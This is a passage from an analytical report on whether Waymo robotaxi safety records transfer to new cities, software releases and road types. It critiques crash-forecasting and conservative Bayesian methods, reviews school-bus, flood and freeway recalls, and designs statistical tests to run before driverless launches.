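The version effect is hard to believe because it implies that the dominant version crashes about 14 times as often as the previous one on the same generation of hardware. More likely, the model assigned too few miles to the dominant version or too many to the others.

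The missing factor also affects Jang's example of an insurer updating a forecast, in which Jang treats three crashes in a new city's first million miles as a bad result. Three would be a good result, because at the average rate of 5.59 crashes per million miles, a fleet would have three or fewer only about one time in five.

Similarity contributes very little to these forecasts. San Francisco's estimated city effect is −0.02, so even if it were Boston's only neighbour, borrowing 87 per cent of that effect would lower Boston's forecast by less than 2 per cent. Jang nevertheless describes that forecast as drawn primarily from San Francisco's experience. The differences between the three medians must come mainly from the six measured features. The crash data provide little information about the effects of these features, because four cities are too few to separate six effects. Jang gave each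 coefficient a standard deviation of 0.5 before seeing the data, and afterwards it was still between 0.34 and 0.47.

### Evidence from cities outside the model

Waymo has not published a crash rate for Miami, Boston or Denver. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records*, an unofficial copy of the federal reports, lists Waymo crashes in Miami, Orlando and Houston in April 2026, but nobody outside the company has the mileage needed to calculate crash rates from them.

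Atlanta allows a rough test of Jang's forecasts, because Jang left it out of the data and Waymo has since published its mileage. Its injury crash rate is 0.81 per million miles, within the range of 0.52 to 0.86 in the other four cities. If 10.7 per cent of its federally reported crashes caused an injury, as in Waymo's reports generally, its total rate of federally reported crashes is about 7.6 per million miles. The same conversion gives 6.3 for all five cities together, fairly close to Jang's average of 5.59. The Atlanta estimate is much closer to the forecasts with the version effect than to those without it, although Jang made no forecast for Atlanta.

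A new forecast for Miami would also have to account for a software version absent from Jang's data. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* lists a crash in Miami-Dade, reported in June 2026, that involved "5th Generation ADS, Version 11". For an unknown version, the model has only its estimate of how much versions vary, which is 1.02 on the logarithmic scale. The new version's rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from one seventh of the baseline to seven times the baseline. An operator's own tests of the new release would presumably narrow that range, but the model cannot take them into account.

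### A belief that the target is no worse

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give earlier evidence partial weight without estimating how cities vary. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from the assessor's confidence, expressed as a number, that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones.

Ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a *prior*, which assigns probabilities to all possible failure rates before the evidence arrives. Two careful assessors may choose different priors and reach different conclusions from the same drives. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few properties of the prior, and the method searches all priors with those properties for the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim. The causal bounds discussed earlier came from a similar search over mechanisms instead of priors.

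Let a be the probability that the ADS fails in a random scenario in the source, and b the same probability in the target. In the example given by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, the assessor is

- 80 per cent sure that a is at most 1 in 10,000
- 80 per cent sure that b is at most 1 in 10,000
- 90 per cent sure that b is no greater than a.

The claim to be supported is the weaker one that b is at most 1 in 1,000. The ADS then completes n source scenarios and m target scenarios without a failure. The probability of each pair of values for a and b changes in proportion to (1 − a)ⁿ(1 − b)ᵐ, the chance of seeing no failures if those values are correct.

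In the paper, confidence in the claim is 0.844 with 200 target scenarios and none from the source. Adding 1,000 source scenarios raises it to about 0.899. Over the range studied, 1,000 source scenarios replace about 120 target scenarios, and each further block of source evidence adds less.

These figures are not quite the worst case. The first one can be checked by hand, because without source evidence only b matters. The least favourable prior puts 80 per cent of the probability at b = 1 in 10,000 and 20 per cent just above 1 in 1,000. The chances of 200 clean scenarios are then 0.980 and 0.819, so the confidence is

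(0.8 × 0.980) / (0.8 × 0.980 + 0.2 × 0.819) ≈ 0.827

With 1,000 source scenarios as well, this prior meets all three conditions:

| Prior probability | Failure probability in the source (a) | Failure probability in the target (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 (it always fails) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0 (it never fails) | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | The same |

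It gives a confidence of 0.847, whereas the paper has 0.899. On these numbers, 1,000 source scenarios count as much as about 160 target scenarios. The general conclusion still holds, since a source scenario counts for only a small fraction of a target scenario.

The third row of the prior limits how much source evidence can raise confidence. In this row, the ADS never fails in the source but fails too often in the target, so a clean source record cannot count against it. As that record grows, this case becomes more probable relative to the first row, where the ADS fails occasionally in both places. The guaranteed confidence peaks at about 0.86 after roughly 2,000 source scenarios, then falls to 0.755 after 10,000, which is lower than with no source evidence. An assessor could prevent this only by adding a condition that rules out or limits such extreme differences between the two places.

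The strength of the "no worse" belief matters more than the length of the source record. The next table shows results for different strengths of that belief, with the same 200 target scenarios.

| Belief that the target is no worse | Guaranteed confidence with 1,000 source scenarios |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 0.76 |
| Source evidence not used | 0.83 |

An assessor who is less than about 88 per cent sure that the target city is no worse than the source would get a better guarantee by leaving out the source evidence.

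The 90 per cent figure comes from the earlier example of a single city that passes from autumn and winter to spring and summer, with the same ADS throughout. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the smaller share of adverse scenarios in the warmer months as a reason for it, but no rule for deriving the figure from that share. They plan to connect the level of confidence to a measure of how well one set of scenarios represents another, and to extend the method to software changes. A company moving from Phoenix to a Boston winter would face harder conditions, so 90 per cent confidence would be difficult to defend.

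The example also falls far short of the standard that a robotaxi has to meet. If a scenario took one mile of driving, a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would mean 1,000 failures per million miles. A failure need not be a crash, but Waymo's federally reported crash rate is only between 5 and 6 per million miles. Supporting a claim at that level would take far more target scenarios than the example's maximum of 500.

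### When the new city is worse in an unmeasured way

Either method could miss differences in local driving habits. Jang's features, for example, do not include following distance. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was injured or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. If drivers in a new city follow more closely, the fleet's crash rate may rise even though its software works as before.

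Hierarchical pooling allows for such surprises. With a spread of 0.38, there would be a 95 per cent chance that the rate in a city unlike any of the others is within a factor of about 2 of the rate its features predict. In the invented example, City B's rate was 5.5 instead of the forecast 4.3, which is well inside that range. A transport formula has no such allowance for a missing selection node. But the estimate of the spread comes from four cities and is very uncertain. A high similarity score also reduces the allowance, even if the score leaves out whatever makes the new city dangerous.

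If the new city is much worse, local crashes eventually correct the estimate, and how soon depends on the weight they get. Suppose the true rate is 12 crashes per million miles, and the fleet has 60 crashes in its first 5 million miles. With the K of 56 million, the city's own record gets a weight of 0.08, and the estimate is 6.1 crashes per million miles. The formula that allows only for chance in the crash counts gives 11.1. An insurer using 6.1 would charge about half of what it needed, and a safety team relying on it would see little reason to stop. Having 60 crashes when the average rate predicts 28 is cause for alarm, whatever the blended estimate is.

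Conservative Bayesian inference assigns a fixed probability, here 10 per cent, to the possibility that the target is worse, and distributes it as unfavourably as the stated conditions permit. This protects against a bad choice of prior but not against misplaced confidence. Suppose b is really 1 in 500, twice the claimed limit. The ADS would still have about a two in three chance of completing 200 target scenarios without a failure. If it did, the assessor would report 85 per cent confidence in a false claim.

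A failure would show that something was wrong, but the published theorem covers only failure-free records, so the assessor would have to derive a new bound. Neither method would identify the cause. With a selection diagram that included following distance, the team would at least know to measure it in supervised driving, where close following is common enough to count within weeks.

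## Failures in service and the assumptions they broke

An ADS that makes a mistake in a new city may make it just as often in the cities where it drove before. To show that the move caused the mistake, an analyst has to compare failures per encounter in the new city and the earlier ones, for example the share of stopped school buses that the cars illegally pass. Recall reports and news stories give the number of failures but rarely the number of encounters. The cases here all involve Waymo, which drives far more rider-only miles than its competitors and so has more chances to fail in public.

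### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by then, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

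Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces its cars' failure to stay stopped for school buses to a software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, so a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. It reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

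Austin's school district, which has cameras on its buses, counted more violations. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from its lawyers dated November 20, lists 19 since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district on November 5 that software updates were in place. Some of those five cars may still have had the old software, because the rollout lasted until November 17.

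The district asked Waymo in a letter to stop driving for about eight hours each school day, around pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Four days after the letter, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would stop and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On December 2, Waymo decided to issue a recall.

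The violations continued after the update. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. There was no crash. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus.

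In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of Waymo's software remedy because most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after the update (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). According to a blog post, NHTSA did not publish the total, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026)).

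If most incidents came after the update, the problem continued, but the update may still have made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, while the period since then includes most of a year. In a hypothetical case with 40 incidents in those nine weeks and 60 in the next 35 school weeks, most would come after the update, yet the weekly number would fall from 4.4 to 1.7. Waymo's figure is also hard to interpret because schools close in summer and not every violation leads to a citation; the earliest incident in Waymo's recall report, for example, did not.

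### New software and a wrong answer

If Waymo's explanation is right, the August software release, rather than the move to Austin, changed how the cars responded to school buses, and it did so in every city that received it. The selection node would then belong on the software version. The broken assumption was that miles driven with older releases showed how the current release would behave.

Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, draws the same conclusion about the old miles in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. But he doubts the explanation, because many of the cars in the videos did not visibly stop or even slow down. A mistaken attempt to get out of the way can't explain why a car never stopped.

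*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations between May 2025 and January 2026. If any of them happened before the August release, that release can't be the only cause.

The January incident had a different cause. The car stopped and sent a request for help, and the remote assistant answered it incorrectly. Remote help would need its own selection node if staff were less familiar with Austin's buses than with those elsewhere, but there is no public evidence that they were. An assistant might make the same error about a bus in Phoenix.

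Differences in state law could also matter. Education Week (2026) reports that every state requires traffic in both directions to stop for a school bus on a two-lane road without a median, but that the rules differ for four-lane roads and roads with medians. The January incident happened on an undivided road with four through lanes, where Texas law requires oncoming traffic to stop. A car configured for a more lenient state would break the law there. Waymo has not cited differences in state law as a cause, and NHTSA has asked whether the cars' approach to school buses varies by location.

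### How many buses did the cars meet?

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the company's cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. If a tenth of these were in Austin, roughly the city's share of Waymo's recent mileage, the cars there met between 200 and 900 stopped buses a week. At 1.5 violations a week, they failed once in every 130 to 600 encounters.

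Over the nine months for which the mileage is known, Waymo drove nearly three times as many miles in each of its older markets, Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, as in Austin. If its cars met buses as often per mile there and failed as often per encounter, each of those cities would have had about four violations a week. Either such violations occurred and hardly anyone recorded them, or something about Austin made them more likely.

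Koopman suspects that some violations go unrecorded, because many districts have no cameras on their buses. If he is right, the selection node, which marks a difference between cities, belongs on the variable for recorded violations.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo where each vehicle had operated and how many times it had encountered a stopped school bus. In a related investigation, NHTSA asked how often each vehicle had driven through a school zone. The public version of Waymo's reply has no figure under that question.

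Comparisons with human drivers have the same gap. Peña said he was confident that Waymo's cars do better around school buses than people do. Koopman argues the opposite by comparing violations per vehicle. Waymo had 24 violations with about 200 cars in Austin, or 12 for every 100 cars, whereas he estimates that about 1 per cent of human drivers were caught. But a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. Waymo's Austin fleet covered 12.6 million miles in nine months, or about 63,000 per car if it had 200 cars throughout. If a private car covers 9,000 miles in that time and meets school buses as often per mile, the twelvefold difference shrinks to less than twofold. Differences in routes or hours could easily explain the rest.

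### Flooded roads in Texas

On April 4, 2026, a crew had to pull an empty Waymo car out of high water in San Antonio. On April 20, another empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Floodwater from Salado Creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026).

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on April 20 the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 cars, and the production dates for the affected systems go back to March 2022. Unlike the school bus problem, which dated from a single release, this weakness may therefore have existed for years without the cars encountering enough flooded fast roads for anyone to notice.

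Driving into the floodwater was mainly a failure of overlap, because the source record included very few miles on flooded, higher-speed roads. The selection node points to conditions, which differ between the cities, but the car's action needs no such node as long as a car in Phoenix would have driven into the same water.

On the day of the second flood, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooded roads. In its reply to the recall report, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required an amended report.

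Even with the restrictions, the cars later drove into water in Atlanta and the Bay Area. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that a Waymo car in Austin held up traffic by stopping at water that human drivers crossed without trouble. Stopping was a safer mistake than driving into deep water, but it suggests that the software still couldn't judge depth well.

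San Antonio is the strongest candidate for a failure of transfer between cities, because it isn't one of the five cities with published crash rates, and floods seem to have been rare in the driving record behind those rates. But nobody has published how many flooded roads the cars met in any city. The cars may have failed at the same rate per flooded road everywhere and met more flooded roads in Texas. In that case, the crash forecast for San Antonio would still have been wrong, but an engineer would look for the fault in the list of conditions rather than in the assumption that the ADS behaves the same way everywhere.

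Waymo reduced its service on the day of the flood but refused to do so for school buses, even though school timetables are much easier to predict than flash floods. Koopman lists several options narrower than the district's request, such as keeping cars away from scheduled bus stops around the times buses are due.

### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo knew that freeways would bring new difficulties when it began offering driverless rides on them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different". One of Waymo's engineering directors added that construction and police activity can differ there.

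Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars driving into construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area. In Phoenix, one car on April 11, 2026 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. Some of the cars had failed to recognise the zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

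No one was hurt, but a passenger told CBS News that he thought he was going to die when his car sped up as it passed construction signs in May, with police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

Waymo recalled 3,871 cars. Between June 16 and 29, it installed new software that was better at recognising construction zones and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also changed its operations so that remote assistants could do more to help a car in a closed lane. It began returning cars to freeways on June 25.

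On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that these two incidents led California's Department of Motor Vehicles to ban Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11.

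The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" to construction workers and others, and said the incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo replied that the construction incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and suspended freeway service in its other markets. Later that month it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic, according to *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* in The Machine Record, an online register of incidents. Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed lanes.

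The June software had also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The police can hold back traffic where there is no construction, so the improvement may not have applied on Interstate 280.

These failures occurred in Waymo's established markets, after the company had moved to a different kind of road. The selection node therefore points to road type, with surface streets as the source and freeways as the target. Many millions of miles on surface streets had provided little evidence about how Waymo's cars would handle cones at freeway speed.

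Waymo cars had already had trouble with a closure in April 2024, when the company used Bay Area freeways only with a human driver on board. One car in San Francisco pulled into an area blocked off by cones near a freeway ramp, and other vehicles followed, leaving six Waymo cars stuck (The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024)). Nobody has published how many closures the cars pass correctly on freeways or other roads, so it's unclear whether they fail more often per closure on freeways or only more dangerously.

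The 16 cars that entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area did so on only four dates, which suggests that several cars made the same mistake at the same closure. Cars with the same software tend to repeat an error until someone changes the software or rearranges the cones. The 16 incidents may therefore provide little more evidence of how often the ADS fails at closures than four independent incidents would.

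### Failures in the home city

In December 2025, a major power failure in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped and blocked other traffic (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). San Francisco was one of Waymo's oldest markets, so moving to a new city did not cause the failure.

Mileage is a poor guide to how a fleet will handle large power failures. A fleet can drive tens of millions of miles in a city and experience only a few, and everything that happens during one counts as roughly one observation. A car might handle a single broken signal well, while hundreds of cars at dark junctions block one another or all need remote help at once. The ordinary driving record hardly covers one condition in the diagram, the state of the traffic lights, so an operator planning to enter another city should not assume that the San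 Francisco miles include it.

CBS News also mentions traffic disruption involving Waymo cars during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, but gives no cause. The cause could have been crowds, closed streets or police directing traffic, and each would put the node on a different variable. Unlike a power failure, the holiday has a fixed date, so an operator can plan for it.

The one case here with an injury involved a much more ordinary situation. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the street near her school from between stopped vehicles, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Using its own model, the company estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That estimate assumes the human driver would also have been going 17 mph, but a careful driver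 might have gone more slowly outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave there.

Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's findings, none of which points to a difference between cities. A pedestrian appearing from behind a vehicle is a standard test scenario, and Los Angeles was an established market.

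| Case | What the earlier record did not cover | Position of the selection node | Count needed to test transfer between cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The August software release | Software version | Stopped school buses met, by city and release |
| School bus, January 12, 2026 | Possibly nothing | Remote help, if its quality differs by city | Questions sent to remote staff, and wrong answers, by city |
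| Floods in San Antonio | Flooded, higher-speed roads | Conditions | Flooded roads met, by city |
| Freeway construction zones | Closures at freeway speed | Road type | Closures met, by city and road type |
| San Francisco power failure | Many dark traffic lights at once | Conditions | Large power failures, by city |
| Child in Santa Monica | Nothing identified | None shown | Children stepping out near schools, by city |

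In most of these cases, the source and the target are two software releases or two kinds of road, not two cities. None of the cases shows that the ADS fails more often per encounter because it has moved to another city, though the school bus and flood cases leave that possibility open. This is only partly reassuring for a company about to launch, because a new city usually brings new conditions and often coincides with new software, so it can expose the same weaknesses.

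### A low crash rate with a repeated failure

When Waymo announced the school bus recall, Peña said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), which covered the flood recall, gave a similar company figure of 13 times safer over 170 million miles. The crash rate can be low despite repeated failures because few violations lead to a crash.

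Austin's fleet drove about 320,000 miles a week, so 1.5 school-bus violations a week are about 4.6 per million miles. If one violation in 1,000 led to an injury crash, which is an invented figure, these violations would add 0.005 injury crashes per million miles to Austin's published rate of 0.52, an increase of less than 1 per cent. The number of violations could double without visibly changing the crash statistics, so analysts have to measure directly whether the cars stop for school buses.

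People who accept all these numbers can still disagree about what Waymo should have done. Koopman wants a robotaxi to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each situation. By that standard, a good average can't make up for passing school buses. The argument for continuing service is that passengers might otherwise travel with human drivers, who crash more often.

This second argument depends on how often a violation would lead to an injury crash. Stopping for the eight hours a day the district requested would remove about 24 per cent of the fleet's weekly miles if it drove evenly around the clock. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so replacing those miles with human driving would add about 0.2 injury crashes a week. On these rough figures, stopping would prevent more injury crashes than it caused only if at least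 one in seven violations led to an injury crash.

The calculation favours continuing service, but it counts a crash that bruises a passenger the same as one that badly hurts a child. It also assumes that human drivers would replace every robotaxi mile and that Waymo had no less disruptive option, although avoiding bus stops at the right times would have removed far fewer miles. The average crash rate is a reasonable argument against shutting down for eight hours, but not against a narrower restriction.

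### What a list of incidents leaves out

A list of incidents can make a new city look worse even when the ADS fails equally often everywhere.

| | Home city | New city |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses met per week | 1,000 | 300 |
| Share passed illegally | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Violations per week | 5 | 1.5 |
| Share of buses with cameras | 10% | 100% |
| Recorded violations per week | 0.5 | 1.5 |

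The new city has three times as many recorded violations, and ten times as many per encounter, only because all its buses have cameras. Conversely, if the ADS really did worse in a city without cameras, the list might contain no incidents.

The number of incidents also grows with the fleet. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles has been falling. A list of incidents also leaves out successes. If an ADS enters ten cities and has trouble with school buses in two, news reports will describe those two, though the other eight are evidence about transfer too.

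With a count of encounters, the test would take about ten weeks. At 300 encounters a week, the new city's cars would meet 3,000 stopped buses in that time. An analyst would expect about 15 violations if the cars failed as often as in the home city. Three times that rate would produce about 45, far too many to attribute to chance. The cars' logs would be a better source than bus cameras because engineers could review them the same way in both cities.

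## Checking the assumptions before driverless service begins

A robotaxi company usually spends months in a new city before it carries the public without a safety operator. People drive the cars first, then the ADS drives under supervision, and finally the supervisor leaves. Each stage produces data that could contradict an assumption behind the city's crash forecast, if the company made the forecast beforehand.

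### What each stage can test

| Stage | What the company can measure | Assumption it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of conditions | Weather, road types and traffic laws | Every condition in the target also occurred in the source (overlap) |
| Mapping, with people driving | Street layouts, and the speeds and gaps in traffic | Other road users behave alike in both cities |
| Driving with a safety operator | Hard braking, conflicts and takeovers per mile | Rates of common events within a stratum are the same |
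| Simulation of local scenarios | Crash probability in situations recorded locally | The scenario library covers what happens in the target |
| Employee-only rides | Unplanned stops, and requests for remote help | The service copes as well as elsewhere with nobody at the wheel |
| Limited public service | Minor crashes on ordinary trips | The forecast crash rate is right |

The company can compare conditions before it sends any cars, but it needs records for both cities that use the same categories. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance give numerical limits for their self-parking car, based partly on an industry guide to describing operational design domains. Heavy rain starts at 7.7 mm an hour, and in the thickest of five grades of fog, visibility is below 60 metres. With limits like these, an analyst can count the hours of each condition in both cities and find any that the source city never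 had.

While people drive the mapping cars, the sensors can record how closely other drivers follow and how often they yield. But other drivers may cut in front of an ADS more often than in front of a human driver, so the company has to repeat these measurements once the ADS is driving. Engineers can also turn local conflicts into simulated scenarios and count how many were missing from their scenario library. The accuracy of the crash probabilities they get from these simulations depends on how realistic the simulator is.

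Employee-only rides are the first without a person in the car to prevent mistakes, but the fleet is small. Twenty cars driving 150 miles a day for 90 days would cover 270,000 miles. At 4.3 crashes per million miles, the rate forecast for City B in the invented three-strata example, they would have about one crash. They would have about two if the true rate were double, and a difference of one crash is too small to tell the company much about which rate is right.

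### A forecast that local driving can contradict

Common events provide a quicker test. Suppose the company wants to know whether the hard-braking rates in City A's logs hold in City B. The table shows invented rates for City A.

| Stratum | Hard braking per 1,000 miles in A | Share of miles in A | Share of miles in B | Events expected in 13,000 miles in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 0.5 | 70% | 45% | 2.9 |
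| Dry, night | 0.7 | 25% | 25% | 2.3 |
| Rain | 2.0 | 5% | 30% | 7.8 |
| Total | | | | 13.0 |

For City B, the reweighting formula gives a forecast of 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 2.0 = 1.0 event per 1,000 miles. The company now wants to know how far it has to drive to detect a rate twice as high.

Let X be the number of events and μ the number expected if the forecast is right. The company raises an alarm if X reaches a threshold c. It wants at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling:

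P(X ≥ c | mean μ) ≤ 0.05 and P(X ≥ c | mean 2μ) ≥ 0.90

If the events are independent, X follows a Poisson distribution, and the smallest whole number μ that meets both conditions is 13, with c = 20. The chance of 20 or more events is 4 per cent if the mean is 13 and 90 per cent if it is 26. At one event per 1,000 miles, the test takes 13,000 miles, which five cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover in 26 days.

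An analyst who skipped the reweighting could reject a sound forecast. At City A's overall rate of 0.625 events per 1,000 miles, the analyst would expect about 8 events in 13,000 miles, and a test with the same limit on false alarms would have a threshold of 14 events. City B would reach that threshold about 43 per cent of the time, even if only its weather differed from City A's.

The overall test can also miss a problem in one stratum. If the rate doubled only in rain, the expected total would rise from 13 to about 21, and the company would reach its threshold only 60 per cent of the time. A separate test for rain needs 6,500 rainy miles, which would take 21,700 miles of driving in City B's usual mix of weather. The company could drive far fewer miles by sending its cars out whenever it rains. Testing each of the three strata separately would raise a false alarm more often, about one time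 in eight at this threshold.

A result below the threshold does not establish that the two cities are alike, because even if the true rate were 50 per cent above the forecast, the result would fall below the threshold about half the time. The calculation also assumes that events are independent. Events cluster, as they did at the freeway closures, so the calculation may overstate how much evidence the company has.

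After an alarm, the analyst can look for the cause by separating how often encounters happen from how the car responds to them. If cut-ins are twice as common in the new city as in City A but the car brakes hard in the same share of them, the difference comes from how other people drive, and the analyst can reweight for it. If the car brakes hard in a larger share of cut-ins, either the cut-ins are tighter or the ADS is responding differently. Engineers can check which by using the distances and speeds in the logs to compare matching cut-ins from the two cities.

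### The same miles and rarer events

The test needs 13 expected events whatever the event is, so the distance depends on how rare it is.

| Event | Forecast rate in City B | Miles needed to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 1 per 1,000 miles | 13,000 |
| Any crash | 4.3 per million miles | 3.0 million |
| Death | 1.19 per 100 million miles (the 2024 US human rate) | 1.1 billion |

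In 13,000 miles, the chance of a fatal crash is about 1 in 6,500 at the human rate and 1 in 3,200 at twice that rate. The company will almost certainly record no deaths in either case, so it can't use the record to tell the two rates apart.

Limited public service can produce enough crashes, counting all kinds, to test the forecast. A fleet of 200 cars driving 150 miles a day would cover 3 million miles in 100 days and have about 13 crashes if the forecast was right. If the actual rate was double the forecast, the fleet would have its 20th crash after about 78 days on average. Because this test exposes the public to the risk, the company has good reason to decide in advance how many crashes would make it stop.

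### Whether proxy events predict crashes equally well

Hard braking is a useful proxy only if it leads to crashes about equally often in both cities. In the invented example, there is one crash for every 250 hard-braking events on dry days and in rain, and one for every 175 on dry nights.

Suppose drivers in City B follow more closely in the rain, so that one hard-braking event in 125 leads to a crash there. The ADS brakes hard as often as predicted, so the hard-braking count gives the company no warning. But the crash rate in rain is 16 per million miles instead of 8, and City B's overall rate is 6.7 instead of 4.3. The selection node belongs on what happens after the car brakes, which the count doesn't measure. The company could find the problem by also measuring the gap to the vehicle behind.

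A low rate of hard braking can mean either that the ADS is driving smoothly or that it is missing hazards. A car that fails to notice a pedestrian, or that passes a stopped school bus without slowing, adds nothing to the hard-braking count. To tell the difference, engineers have to review encounters where the car should have slowed down, whether or not it did.

Takeovers by the safety operator have a different weakness, because they depend on the operator's caution as well as on the ADS. A newly hired team in City B might intervene earlier than an experienced team in City A. California used to require companies to report every deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. It dropped the requirement in 2026 because these reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies now report takeovers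 made in response to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the ADS from driving reliably.

The new reports are probably better for judging whether the equipment works, but they may leave out events that help show whether safety evidence carries over to another city. An operator who takes over because local drivers habitually ignore a lane marking has found a difference between the cities, even if nothing malfunctioned. A company can keep its own record of such takeovers and train operators in both cities to intervene at the same point.

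### Waymo's readiness reviews

In 2020, Waymo described a procedure that treated a new place much like other major changes. It required a readiness review before any new software version, major hardware change, move to driverless operation or significant expansion of the ODD. Senior managers from Waymo's safety, engineering and product teams sat on a board that decided the most important safety questions.

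Before such a review, Waymo estimated how the ADS would perform without a driver in that ODD. Its engineers used both log replay and supervised driving. For the supervised driving, they simulated only what would have happened after each takeover. Waymo considered this method more credible because the software itself had driven most of the way, but it considered neither simulation nor real driving sufficient on its own.

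The reviews covered crashes, traffic violations and trips that the car failed to complete. Waymo set different limits for different ODDs and gave most weight to severe events, but it published no figures for these limits. By September 2020 it had driven more than 20 million miles, of which only 74,000 were driverless, so the reviews relied almost entirely on supervised driving and simulation.

Waymo described a shorter routine in November 2025, when it began driverless operation in Miami and announced plans for it in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) says that in each new city the company compares the car's driving with a "proven baseline", looks for local peculiarities and refines the software where necessary. If Waymo adjusts the baseline for local conditions, the comparison is a test of invariance much like the one for City B, although after any refinement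 the baseline comes from an older version of the software. Waymo does not explain how it calculates the baseline, which events it counts or what result would delay a launch. Outsiders therefore can't tell how demanding the comparison is, or whether the car has failed it in any city.

Waymo's launches in 2026 followed the usual stages. In the four cities after Miami, it first invited selected users of its app, according to TechCentral.ie's *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (2026). Waymo opened the service to everyone in Miami and Orlando in April, about five months after Miami's first driverless trips. It opened the Dallas service to everyone on August 4 (Waymo, 2026).

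Waymo announced employee-only rides in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver in *From the road* (2026), published in July. Quartz (2026) reported that the company gave no date for public rides in those cities. Summer rides in Denver can't test how the cars handle snow. Waymo also said in the announcement that it was starting to test a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist on board, the same supervised stage it uses for a new city.

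### California's rules for a new area

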